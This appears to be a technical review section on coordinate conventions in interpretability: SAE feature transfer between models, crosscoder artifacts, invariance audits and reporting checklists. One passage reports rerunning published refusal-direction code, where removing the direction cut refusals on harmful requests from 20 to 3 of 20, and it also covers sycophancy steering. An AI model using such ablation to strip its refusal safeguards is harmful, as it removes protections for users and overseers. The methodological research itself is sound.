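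High cosines between the decoder directions of autoencoders trained on different models are hard to reconcile with random rotations between the models' activations. A decoder's directions are in the same coordinates as the activations it reconstructs, so if the activations rotate, the decoder directions should rotate with them. After a random rotation in 512 dimensions, a direction's best match among 4,096 others would have a cosine of only about 0.16. The autoencoders may have started from the same random weights, with many decoder directions barely moving during training. Starting them from different random weights, and counting only features that are often active, would test this.

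The cosine between two features' decoder directions doesn't measure when the features are active, and it compares directions in coordinates that may be unrelated. McCann recommends reporting the cosine together with the explained variance before and after rotation.

### Are the rotations uniformly random?

McCann makes a stronger claim, that the rotations between seeds look like uniform random draws from all possible rotations. One piece of evidence is the distance between R and the identity matrix I, which satisfies

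‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R),

where d is the width of the stream. For Pythia the average distance was 31.99, against a prediction of 32.00 for a random rotation. By the formula, this means only that the diagonal entries of R average 0.0006, so coordinates with the same number in two seeds are unrelated. A random reordering of the coordinates would give nearly the same distance. McCann rules that out separately, because R was not much closer to the nearest reordering than to the identity.

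The other main evidence is that the eigenvalues of R are spread around the unit circle like those of a random rotation, with a p-value of 1.000. This test is weak. It assumes independent values, but the eigenvalues of a large rotation tend to spread out evenly, and testing each matrix separately does not remove that dependence. A random reordering of the coordinates would also pass. In directions where the activations hardly vary, Procrustes mostly fits noise, which would itself produce a random-looking rotation.

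In a LessWrong post about the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann asks readers to look most closely at this claim and at a result comparing checkpoints from steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one training run. For this pair, rotation raised explained variance from −0.86 to 0.73. The rotation matrix R was 16.81 from the identity matrix, which McCann takes to mean that training covers about half the range of possible rotations. But the distance formula implies that the diagonal entries of R average 0.72, which suggests that most coordinates largely kept their identity during training.

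There is direct evidence that models' coordinate axes are not entirely random. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) paired each coordinate of one model with the most strongly correlated coordinate of another, then measured the correlation on new sentences. The correlation averaged 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small, but the models' own axes gave the higher correlation in all 12 pairs of models. Uniformly random axes should produce no difference.

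In pairs of Pythia models that differed only in seed and data order, the advantage of the trained axes grew from 0.003 before training to 0.014 at the end. The best rotation de Varda and colleagues found aligned the models far better than the models' own axes did. Treating separately trained models as random rotations of each other is therefore a good first approximation, but not exact.

### Steering vectors between separately trained models

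McCann also took three steering vectors from one Pythia seed and added them to other seeds without rotating them. They changed the output distribution 1.8 to 10 times as much as in the original seed. McCann calls this inverted transfer, but the effect was measured with KL divergence, which doesn't show the direction of a change. A randomly rotated vector should point in an unrelated direction, not the opposite one. The paper's abstract states that a fitted rotation transfers steering vectors, whereas *Features of SAEs are universal* lists this as a prediction still to be tested.

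*Atlas-Alignment* (2025) suggests that steering vectors can be transferred between models, though imperfectly. It translated vectors from one model to another and compared them with vectors computed directly in the target model. The directly computed vectors worked best in most settings.

### Coordinates that fine-tuned models inherit

Models that descend from the same base model are much easier to compare. Sweeney matched coordinates between public checkpoints by their activations, allowing for sign flips, and counted how many matched the coordinate with the same index.

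| Pair of models | Coordinates that kept their number |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B and its mathematics version | 96.2% |
| Base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, SmolLM2-360M and Llama-3.2-1B | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and its parent, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 100% |
| The same DeepSeek model and Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a relative | 91.5% |
| The same DeepSeek model and Qwen2-1.5B, from an earlier pretraining run | 0.2% |

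The coordinates of a model and its parent match closely enough to identify the parent among several related checkpoints. But a coordinate can keep its number while its activations change. Between Qwen2.5-1.5B and its mathematics version, the median correlation of matched coordinates was only 0.30 in absolute value.

When one model is derived from another, fitting a map between their coordinates can make transfer worse. Sweeney trained an autoencoder on the base Qwen model and applied it to the mathematics version, where it had an explained variance of 0.33 with the coordinates unchanged and −0.12 after a Procrustes rotation. A new autoencoder trained on the mathematics model reached 0.67. The few sign flips in the fitted matching were also unreliable, since none of the 29 recurred across all four sets of text. For sentiment steering, the rotation improved transfer in one direction and worsened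 it in the other.

### Matching along a training run

If someone has relabelled a model's coordinates and then continued training, one can either match the final checkpoints directly or match each saved checkpoint to the next and combine the results. Sweeney compared both approaches on fine-tuning runs that started from known relabellings, with a checkpoint every two steps.

| Coordinates recovered between two runs | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
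|---|---|---|
| Direct match after 200 steps | 61.3% | 70.8% |
| Chain of matches after 200 steps | 96.2% | 88.6% |
| Direct match after 1,500 steps | 60.3% | 70.3% |
| Chain of matches after 1,500 steps | 91.1% | 66.9% |
| Keeping the original relabelling | 100% | 100% |

Coordinates are easy to match between neighbouring checkpoints, where changes are small, but when these matches are chained together, later matches don't correct earlier errors. In the worst Llama run, two links in the chain mismatched 1,901 and 2,017 of the 2,048 coordinates. Of the 592 links after that, 587 were perfect, but the full chain matched only 0.29 percent of the coordinates correctly.

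These errors also affect interventions. After 1,500 steps on Qwen, steering vectors moved with the chain had 80.5 percent of the effect of newly computed ones, compared with 18.4 percent for vectors moved by matching each final checkpoint to the shared base.

The chain needs 1,502 fits for each pair of runs. Keeping the original relabelling needs none, and it made no errors in these experiments because training never exchanged the coordinates' roles. A researcher who knows a model's history should therefore use it, and fit a map only when the history is missing.

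### Separately pretrained models

Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B have the same width but come from different pretraining runs. Sweeney fitted several maps between their activations on one set of text and tested them on another. R² is the share of the target's variance that the mapped activations predict.

| Map | R² on new text |
|---|---|
| Same coordinate numbers | −0.971 |
| Reordering | −0.742 |
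| Reordering with sign flips | −0.722 |
| Rotation | 0.146 |
| Ridge regression, a general linear map | 0.467 |

No relabelling of the coordinates comes close to working. If the mapped activations have the same total variance as the target, R² equals 2c − 1, where c is the overall correlation between them. An R² of −0.971 then means a correlation of about 0.01, and 0.146 means about 0.57. The rotation captures a real relationship, but it can't shrink uncertain predictions. Multiplying all its predictions by 0.57 would raise R² to about 0.33, closing more than half of the gap to ridge regression.

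A few single coordinates seem to correspond across models. Sweeney kept only the pairs that matched in the same way on three kinds of text, which left 28 of 896 coordinates for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen models. Changing both coordinates in a pair by eight standard deviations produced weakly correlated shifts in the two models' logits, with an average correlation of 0.18.

### Why the results differ

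A rotation seems to work very well between Pythia seeds, with scores of 0.85 to 0.99, and poorly between Qwen generations, with a score of 0.146. Part of this difference arises because the scores measure different things. Sweeney's R² measures how closely the rotated activation for each token matches the other model's activation for that token. McCann's explained variance measures only how well an autoencoder can reconstruct the rotated activation, and in the toy models the autoencoder could reconstruct even random noise.

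The two studies also weight the coordinates differently. Sweeney gave every coordinate the same variance, while McCann only subtracted the mean. If one of 100 coordinates holds 95 percent of the variance and matches perfectly between the models, while the other 99 are unrelated, R² is 0.90 on the raw activations and −0.98 after standardization.

Unusual tokens can have the same effect as unusual coordinates. De Varda and colleagues left out the first token of each sentence because its activations had norms orders of magnitude larger in most models, which inflated their results. Sweeney left out the first two tokens and the activations with the largest norms when testing the autoencoder on Qwen, and in that test a rotation failed even between closely related models. McCann does not describe any such exclusion, or any test of the rotations on text outside the batch used to fit them.

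A map with a low R² can still be useful. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) fitted rotations between language models trained separately on different languages. The remaining error was 0.79 to 0.93 times the size of the target's activations, or an R² of roughly 0.14 to 0.38, close to Sweeney's result. But 93 percent of the error lay outside the ten directions in which the target's activations varied most, and more flexible maps did no better in a retrieval test.

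The models also differ. The Pythia seeds share an architecture and a dataset and have 70 million parameters. The two Qwen models have 1.5 billion, and their developers changed the training between generations. Sweeney also fitted a single rotation for three layers together, whereas McCann fitted one for each site. No experiment varies these factors one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributes to the gap. Differences in measurement could account for much of it, and computing Sweeney's R² on the Pythia seeds would test this with little compute.

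### The units of a feature's activation

Even with a correct map between models, an autoencoder feature's activation has no natural unit. If the activation is 2 and the feature's decoder direction has length 3, the feature contributes a vector of length 6 to the reconstruction. Multiplying the feature's encoder weights and bias by 10 and dividing its decoder direction by 10 changes the activation to 20 and the direction's length to 0.3, but the contribution stays the same. If the encoder uses ReLU, any positive factor can replace 10, and a ReLU neuron can be rescaled in the same way.

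Feature activations can be compared only under a stated convention. One can fix every decoder direction at length 1, as McCann did, or multiply each activation by the length of its decoder direction.

The convention for the length of decoder directions also affects training. A common way to make activations sparse is to add an L1 penalty, which penalizes their sum. Without a convention, the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by shrinking all its activations and lengthening its decoder directions. Another way is to keep only the k most active features, but then the ranking ignores length. A feature with activation 4 and length 1 ranks above one with activation 2 and length 3, even though it contributes less (4 compared with 6).

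The scale of the input matters as well, because many researchers multiply a model's activations by a constant before training an autoencoder. Suppose an autoencoder was trained on halved activations, and one of its features subtracts 1 from its input before applying ReLU. A token that gives this feature an input of 3 activates it at 2. With the original activations, the input is 6 and the feature activates at 5, so it adds five times its decoder direction to the reconstruction when it should add four times. A token with an input of 0.8 should not activate the feature, but with the original activations the input is 1.6 and it does. To use the autoencoder on unscaled activations, one has to halve the encoder weights and double the decoder directions and the decoder's bias.

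### Crosscoders and features that look exclusive

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, often a base model and the chat model fine-tuned from it. Each feature has one activation for both models but a separate decoder direction for each. Researchers compare the lengths of the two directions to see which model uses the feature:

Δ = ½ (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)).

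A Δ of 0.5 means that a feature's directions in the base and chat models have equal lengths, and a Δ of 1 means that the base model's direction has length zero. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) call a feature chat-only if Δ is above 0.9 and shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6. They show that the usual L1 penalty can make a feature look chat-only even when both models have it.

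This can happen when the penalty shrinks the weaker direction to zero. Suppose a concept has strength 3 in the chat model and 0.9 in the base model, the feature's activation is 1, and the penalty is 2 per unit of decoder length s. For the chat model, the crosscoder minimizes (3 − s)² + 2s, which gives a length of 2. For the base model, it minimizes (0.9 − s)² + 2s, which gives a length of 0. Δ is then 1, although the true strengths would give 0.85.

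Training with this penalty can also split one shared concept into two features. A shared feature with a direction of length 1 in each model incurs the same penalty as a chat-only feature of length 1 plus a base-only feature of length 1, so the penalty does not favor the shared one. Minder and colleagues found such pairs of features pointing in exactly the same direction.

Latent Scaling detects both problems by measuring how well each chat-only feature explains the base model's activations when its chat direction is rescaled to fit. In crosscoders for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the L1 penalty produced 3,176 chat-only features, and most of them failed this test. A crosscoder trained with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features across a batch of text, largely avoided both problems. BatchTopK doesn't penalize decoder length, and splitting a concept uses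 up two of the fixed number of places instead of one.

Minder and colleagues supported this result with an intervention. They added features to the base model's activations, ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result, and measured how much the output differed from the chat model's usual output. With BatchTopK, the half of the features with the highest Δ closed 50 percent of the gap early in a response, and the other half closed 6 percent. With the L1 penalty, the features with the highest Δ did no better than the rest, but Latent Scaling still identified the useful ones.

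Δ also depends on the scale of each model's residual stream. If someone made the chat model's whole stream ten times larger, normalization would keep the model's output almost the same, but the chat decoder directions would have to be ten times longer. A feature with equal decoder lengths in both models would then move from a Δ of 0.5 to 0.95, well inside the chat-only range, and its Latent Scaling ratio would fall from 1 to 0.1. Minder and colleagues saw a mild version of this in Gemma, where the chat model's larger activations shifted the whole distribution of Δ upwards. Scaling both models' activations to the same average length before training removes the dependence.

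Training can also bias the comparison the other way. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) points out that training a crosscoder to reconstruct both models at once favours shared features over those exclusive to one model.

The cosine between a feature's two decoder directions can show whether the feature means the same thing in both models only if the models share coordinates. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared a mixture-of-experts model with an ordinary one and found many features that looked shared, judging by the lengths of their decoder vectors, but had a cosine near zero, and some with a cosine near −1. For a chat model and its base, a cosine near zero would suggest that the feature differs between them, because the chat model inherits the base model's coordinates. For separately trained models, a cosine near zero is expected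 even if the feature means the same thing in both.

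## Invariance checks and what a paper should report

A component count should be the same in every equivalent copy of a model, but a steering vector has to change with the coordinates or it stops working. Researchers can deal with arbitrary coordinates in four ways, and the right one depends on what they want to claim.

### Four ways to make a claim safe

| Repair | When it fits | Example | Main weakness |
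|---|---|---|---|
| Use an invariant measure | The claim is about what the model, or a part of it, computes | A head's QK matrix instead of its query matrix | Can discard information that the question needs |
| Put the model in a canonical form first | An existing tool works only on coordinates | Giving each query-key pair equal norms | Ties and near-ties make the form unstable |
| Carry the map along with the result | The result is itself a vector or a list of coordinates | Moving a steering vector to a relabelled copy | Needs a recorded or reliably fitted map |
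| Declare the coordinates special | The claim is about one checkpoint as stored | Predicting rounding error from outlier coordinates | The claim does not extend to equivalent models |

An invariant measure is usually the best choice where one exists, because readers don't have to know which coordinates the author used. But there may not be one for the object being studied. For example, Kim's invariant gradient score applies to a whole LoRA adapter but not to its separate rank coordinates, because those change with the basis.

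A canonical form lets researchers keep using a tool that depends on coordinates, but the rule that defines the form must give the same result for every equivalent copy. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* suggests whitening, which fixes lengths and angles but not axes, because whitened activations stay white after any rotation. Ordering directions by singular value fixes the axes too, up to sign, unless two singular values are equal. If two values are close, such as 3.01 and 2.99, a little fine-tuning can reverse their order and so swap the numbering of directions 1 and 2.

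A recorded map is much safer than a fitted one for moving a result between models, because a fitting procedure always returns some map. Sweeney shuffled tokens so that the activations of two models no longer corresponded, and the best signed matching still had negative signs on 49.7 percent of coordinates. A fitted map with half its signs negative is therefore no evidence that any coordinate flipped.

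For models fine-tuned from the same base, leaving the coordinates unchanged is often best. Sweeney moved a film-review adapter from the mathematics version of Qwen2.5-1.5B to the base model. The base model's accuracy was 54.9 percent without the adapter. With the adapter, it was 84.4 percent in unchanged coordinates, 84.2 percent after a fitted signed permutation and 83.3 percent after a fitted rotation.

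A paper can reasonably declare the coordinates special when a coordinate number serves only as a label. Sweeney cites a study by Dai and colleagues that linked the fact that Dublin is Ireland's capital to neurons 2,141 and 1,122 in two layers of BERT. Anyone with the same checkpoint can use these numbers to find the neurons, just as anyone with the same edition of a book can use its page numbers. The numbers don't describe how language models in general store the fact.

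### The audit, step by step

The procedures of Kim, Sweeney and Karasan combine into one audit:

1. Name the symmetry group, and check on paper that it is exact for this architecture and that it acts on the objects in the claim.
2. Draw random members of the group, using recorded seeds.
3. Run the original and rewritten models on the same inputs, and confirm that their logits agree within floating-point error. Discard the run if they don't.
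4. Recompute the measure, and any decision based on it, such as which heads to prune.
5. Repeat the measurement on the original weights with new random seeds, and compare this rerun noise with the change that the rewriting caused.
6. Map the new result back to the original coordinates, and compare it with the old one again.

Choosing the wrong group in step 1 can produce a false pass. Relabelling the residual stream doesn't affect the activations of MLP neurons, so a list of important neurons would pass this test even if its numbering were arbitrary. Testing the list requires reordering the neurons. If a component has no exact symmetry, Kim recommends reporting that and stopping, because applying an approximate symmetry would change behaviour as well as coordinates.

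Kim recommends drawing scale factors from three ranges: 0.5 to 2, 0.25 to 4, and 0.125 to 10. Testing only the narrowest range would understate how much the measure can vary, but readers could dismiss a failure in the widest as artificial. Random draws can reveal a failure but can't prove invariance. For example, the norm of a weight matrix multiplied by the norm of its gradient passes every test with scale factors but fails when a matrix G mixes coordinates.

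The logit check in step 3 needs 32-bit arithmetic. Kim also turned off TF32, a faster GPU mode with lower precision. Even so, rescaling one layer of GPT-2-large changed 0.0492 percent of its next-token predictions, which Kim attributes to rounding.

Researchers should also confirm that the check fails when it ought to. One control is to flip signs independently in a LayerNorm model, which isn't invariant to such flips. Sweeney used another on TinyLlama, which has no biases, by adding biases to the outputs of the first layer's attention and MLP blocks and then relabelling the stream. The logits stayed the same when Sweeney relabelled the biases too, but otherwise changed by as much as 10.1. Controls like these can expose a faulty check, such as code that mistakenly compares the original model with itself.

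Step 5 matters for measures that use random sampling. In Karasan's study of parallel analysis, for instance, new seeds changed no decisions, so random sampling did not explain the changes after rotation. A measure computed directly from weights does not vary between runs, so any change larger than rounding error means the measure is not invariant.

Step 6 separates results that only need translating from results that still depend on the coordinates after translation. If relabelling changes a list of the ten largest coordinates, undoing the relabelling restores the list. But rescaling a model's heads leaves their names unchanged, so there is nothing to translate, and a gradient ranking that differs after rescaling still differs after step 6.

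### What an audit should record

Kim proposes reporting four numbers: the maximum logit difference, the rank correlation between the scores before and after rewriting, the share of the top k components that stay in the top k, and the change in the final decision. The paper's checklist adds the share of predictions that changed and the ratio of the average scores.

For example, suppose rewriting a model changes the scores of five heads as follows.

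| | Head A | Head B | Head C | Head D | Head E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Score after | 3 | 7 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

The average score is 5 before and after the rewriting, but the rank correlation is only 0.3, and only one of the top two heads stays in the top two. Pruning one head would remove E both times, but pruning two would remove D and E before the rewriting and A and E after it. The audit therefore has to use the same k and decision rule as the study it tests.

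Decisions can also change when the ranking doesn't. Doubling every score preserves the order but can push many scores over a fixed threshold. This matters in private training, which shrinks an example's gradient if its norm exceeds a threshold, to limit how much the model can reveal about that example. Kim set the threshold at the original model's median gradient norm. Rescaling the model then changed whether the gradient would be shrunk for 20.8 percent of examples in the median audit and half in the worst.

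A report should give both the overlap between the two decisions and the difference in performance, since pruning different heads sometimes leaves accuracy almost the same.

Kim suggests interpreting the results by range. A decision that is stable in all three ranges can count as evidence about the model's function, at least under the tested symmetry. If the decision changes only in the widest range, it is usable as long as the author states a convention. If it changes in the narrowest range, it needs a canonical form or a different score, because Kim argues that ordinary checkpoints already vary this much. This overstates the variation, since the natural imbalances Kim measured were much smaller than even the narrowest range. Comparing an unmodified checkpoint with its balanced form would show more directly whether its natural scales affect the decision.

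### Audits of published pipelines

Sweeney applied this kind of audit to four published methods that can produce numbered coordinates or neurons. Sweeney reordered MLP neurons in the BERT audit, and reordered and sign-flipped residual stream coordinates in the others.

| Method | Largest error after rewriting | Names shared before mapping back | After mapping back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating facts in BERT's neurons | 0.000032 in the MLP | 0 of 2 | Both |
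| Refusal direction in Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.000034 in the logits | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Gradient times activation in four language models | 0.000021 in the logits | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Sycophancy steering in TinyLlama | 0.000029 in the steering effect (average) | 0 of 10 on average | Steering effect preserved |

For the refusal audit, Sweeney reran the code that Arditi and colleagues released with their 2024 paper. The code subtracts a model's average activation on 128 harmless requests from its average on 128 harmful ones. Removing the selected direction from the model's activations reduced refusals from 20 to 3 out of 20 harmful requests. At the layer and token where Arditi and colleagues had found their direction, Sweeney's closely matched theirs, with a cosine of 0.984.

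None of these audits overturned a published finding. The sets of ten coordinates were almost certain to stop overlapping, because two random sets of ten from 4,096 share only 0.024 members on average. The more informative result is that mapping back restored the original coordinate numbers or, in the sycophancy case, that the vector still worked after the change of coordinates. Refusal directions and sycophancy vectors are therefore sound to study, as long as nobody treats their coordinate numbers as facts about refusal or sycophancy. Karasan found a much more serious problem with component counts, which no relabelling can translate back.

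### A reporting list

The following list is based on the problems described so far and is not an established standard. The second column shows the entries for the composition scores that Yamagiwa and colleagues computed.

| What to state | Composition scores in GPT-2-small |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint and loader version | GPT-2-small, TransformerLens 2.16.1 |
| Weight processing | None in the main comparison; gains folded and matrices centred in a repeat |
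| Storage decoding | Formulas treat vectors as columns; TransformerLens treats them as rows |
| Sign of differences | Not applicable, since the score is never negative |
| Inner product | Euclidean, in the coordinates of the residual stream |
| Transform and normalization | No transform; norm of the product divided by the product of the norms |
| Reference point | Other pairs of heads; about 0.036 if the earlier head writes in random directions |
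| Symmetry group tested | By algebra: any invertible change inside a head, and rotations of the whole stream |

The entry on weight processing matters most here, because most of the top connections changed when the researchers processed the weights. The entry on storage can also prevent a serious mistake, because a head's OV matrix in the study's notation is the transpose of its OV matrix in TransformerLens. Both are square, so putting the wrong one into the formula raises no error message, but the score then compares what the later head reads with what the earlier head reads instead of what the earlier head writes.

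Wang's study of connections between components is a good model for the entry on weight processing. It names the loader, gives the folding formula and states that folding can't remove LayerNorm's division of each token's vector by a number that depends on the token. This number scales everything a head reads at that token equally, so it can't change which earlier component contributes most there, but it can affect comparisons between tokens.

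The checkpoint entry may need more than a model's name, since a rotated copy can have the same name and nearly the same outputs. A hash of the model's files, which is a short code computed from their contents, would distinguish the original from the copy. Kim records this hash for each model, along with the software versions.

Steering studies should also report how much each intervention changed the activations. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) found that edits along different directions can differ in size even when all the directions have length 1.

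### Existing checklists

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) says that interpretability has no widely enforced standard for auditing experiments. It cites precedents in other fields, such as MIAME, which lists the minimum information that biologists should report about microarray experiments, and GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of medical evidence. The paper's own example guidelines include testing a method on random models and repeating activation patching with several sets of prompts. Its main tables of guidelines don't mention coordinates, weight processing or storage formats.

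Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, suggest judging interpretability claims by their faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. A coordinate audit would fit most naturally under stability. *Position* (2026) argues that authors should disclose the assumptions that let them draw causal conclusions from their evidence, and audits ten well-known papers for such disclosures.

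Checklists also have limits. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) presents MechEvalAgent, an AI system that evaluates interpretability research by running the code as well as reading the write-up. It used a checklist to evaluate 30 pieces of research by humans and AI agents, which made the results easy to compare, but its developers noticed that it could find more problems without the checklist. Lan and colleagues likewise warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour, and recommend that guidelines set only minimum requirements. The eight entries above are such a minimum, and a paper could include them all and still be wrong.

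### Findings that changed with a convention

Few published corrections name a convention as the cause. Reblitz-Richardson provides the clearest examples, in a paper describing six results from one research program that looked like findings until a check showed that the measurement had failed. At least two of these failures came from conventions covered earlier: attributing writes without applying the block's normalization, and comparing directions with a random baseline dominated by a few large coordinates.

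Two models seemed to differ in what influenced their decisions, but this result depended on the choice of layer. One model was measured after the layer where its answer was already settled. Reblitz-Richardson therefore recommends stating the depth of a measurement relative to the point where the model's answer is settled.

In other cases, later researchers corrected a type of claim rather than a single paper. Dinh and colleagues showed that rescaling could change a network's flatness, and Minder and colleagues showed that many features that seemed exclusive to chat models were not. Lan and colleagues describe a related dispute in which two peer-reviewed papers gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third paper found that both were partly right but could not be compared because they used different experimental methods. That dispute was about method more broadly, not only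 coordinates.

The small number of corrections could mean that conventions rarely change conclusions, or that researchers rarely check. Repeating a random sample of published analyses under a second reasonable convention would help distinguish these explanations.

### Objections to the standard

Invariance doesn't make a measure valid. A measure that returns 7 for every model passes every invariance check but gives no information about the models. A carefully measured effect can also have the wrong explanation. Eftekharizadeh gave language models multiple-choice questions along with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. In three models, the sentence raised the probability of choosing that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points. The study then tested whether the models used this cue again when explaining their choice.

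In one model, a direction in the activations predicted the cue with an R² of 0.95. For all three seeds, changing the activations along this direction affected the explanation more than changing them along a comparable random direction. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels produced 61 to 76 percent of that effect, so most of the effect did not depend on which cue the model was given. An invariance audit would not have detected this, because rotating the model would move the activations and both fitted directions together.

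Invariance is necessary but not sufficient for claims about what a model computes. A measure that passes the invariance checks still needs controls, such as scrambled labels and cases with a known answer.

Another objection is that requiring invariance under too large a group erases real information, as happened when Wentworth's proposal allowed any smooth change of coordinates. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) gives a principled way to limit the group based on the task. Suppose a network represents the directions of arrows, and we rotate every arrow by 90 degrees before the network encodes it. If the task is to tell whether two arrows point the same way, the new representation works as well as the old one, so the difference between them is arbitrary. If the task is to detect arrows that point up, the same readout detects the wrong arrows. This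 task breaks the symmetry, so a measure no longer has to ignore the rotation.

The group should therefore contain only changes that preserve everything the claim is about. For a claim about a transformer's internal mechanism, the changes its architecture allows are a good starting point, since they preserve attention patterns and what each component contributes. Authors could also make the test too easy by choosing a very small group, so the reporting list includes the choice of group.

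Ordinary fine-tuning rarely produces an exact rewriting, since it mostly leaves coordinates where they were. But a rewriting can make a large difference when it does occur, as another of Sweeney's experiments shows. Sweeney fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, one to sort news articles into four topics and one on Yelp reviews, and averaged their weights. The merged model sorted the news with 91.2 percent accuracy. When Sweeney relabelled one copy's coordinates before averaging, accuracy fell to 27.0 percent, close to guessing. Fitting a signed permutation before averaging restored it to 91.3 percent.

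The relabelling in this experiment was artificial, but compression tools do rescale and rotate models, and loading the same checkpoint with different defaults also changes its weights. An engineer who works with a single untouched checkpoint may reasonably accept the risk. But if a researcher claims that a number describes what the model computes, one equivalent copy with a different number is enough to refute the claim, however rarely such copies occur.

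The last objection is that these checks take too much compute. Sweeney's audits used 5 to 30 prompts and took tens of minutes for a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, mostly spent loading and running the model. They needed one GPU with at least 48 gigabytes of memory, or half that for smaller models. Kim's full set of experiments, which covers many models and symmetries, ran overnight on four H100 GPUs. Some invariant measures need more compute than the audit itself. For example, scoring every head of GPT-2-large by removing it takes 720 extra runs over the test data.

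Researchers need to do much of this work only once, because a proof that a measure is invariant holds for every model with the same architecture. They can also test the code on a small model first. For a very large model, they would then need only the logit check and a few recomputed measurements to catch errors in how the code handles that checkpoint.
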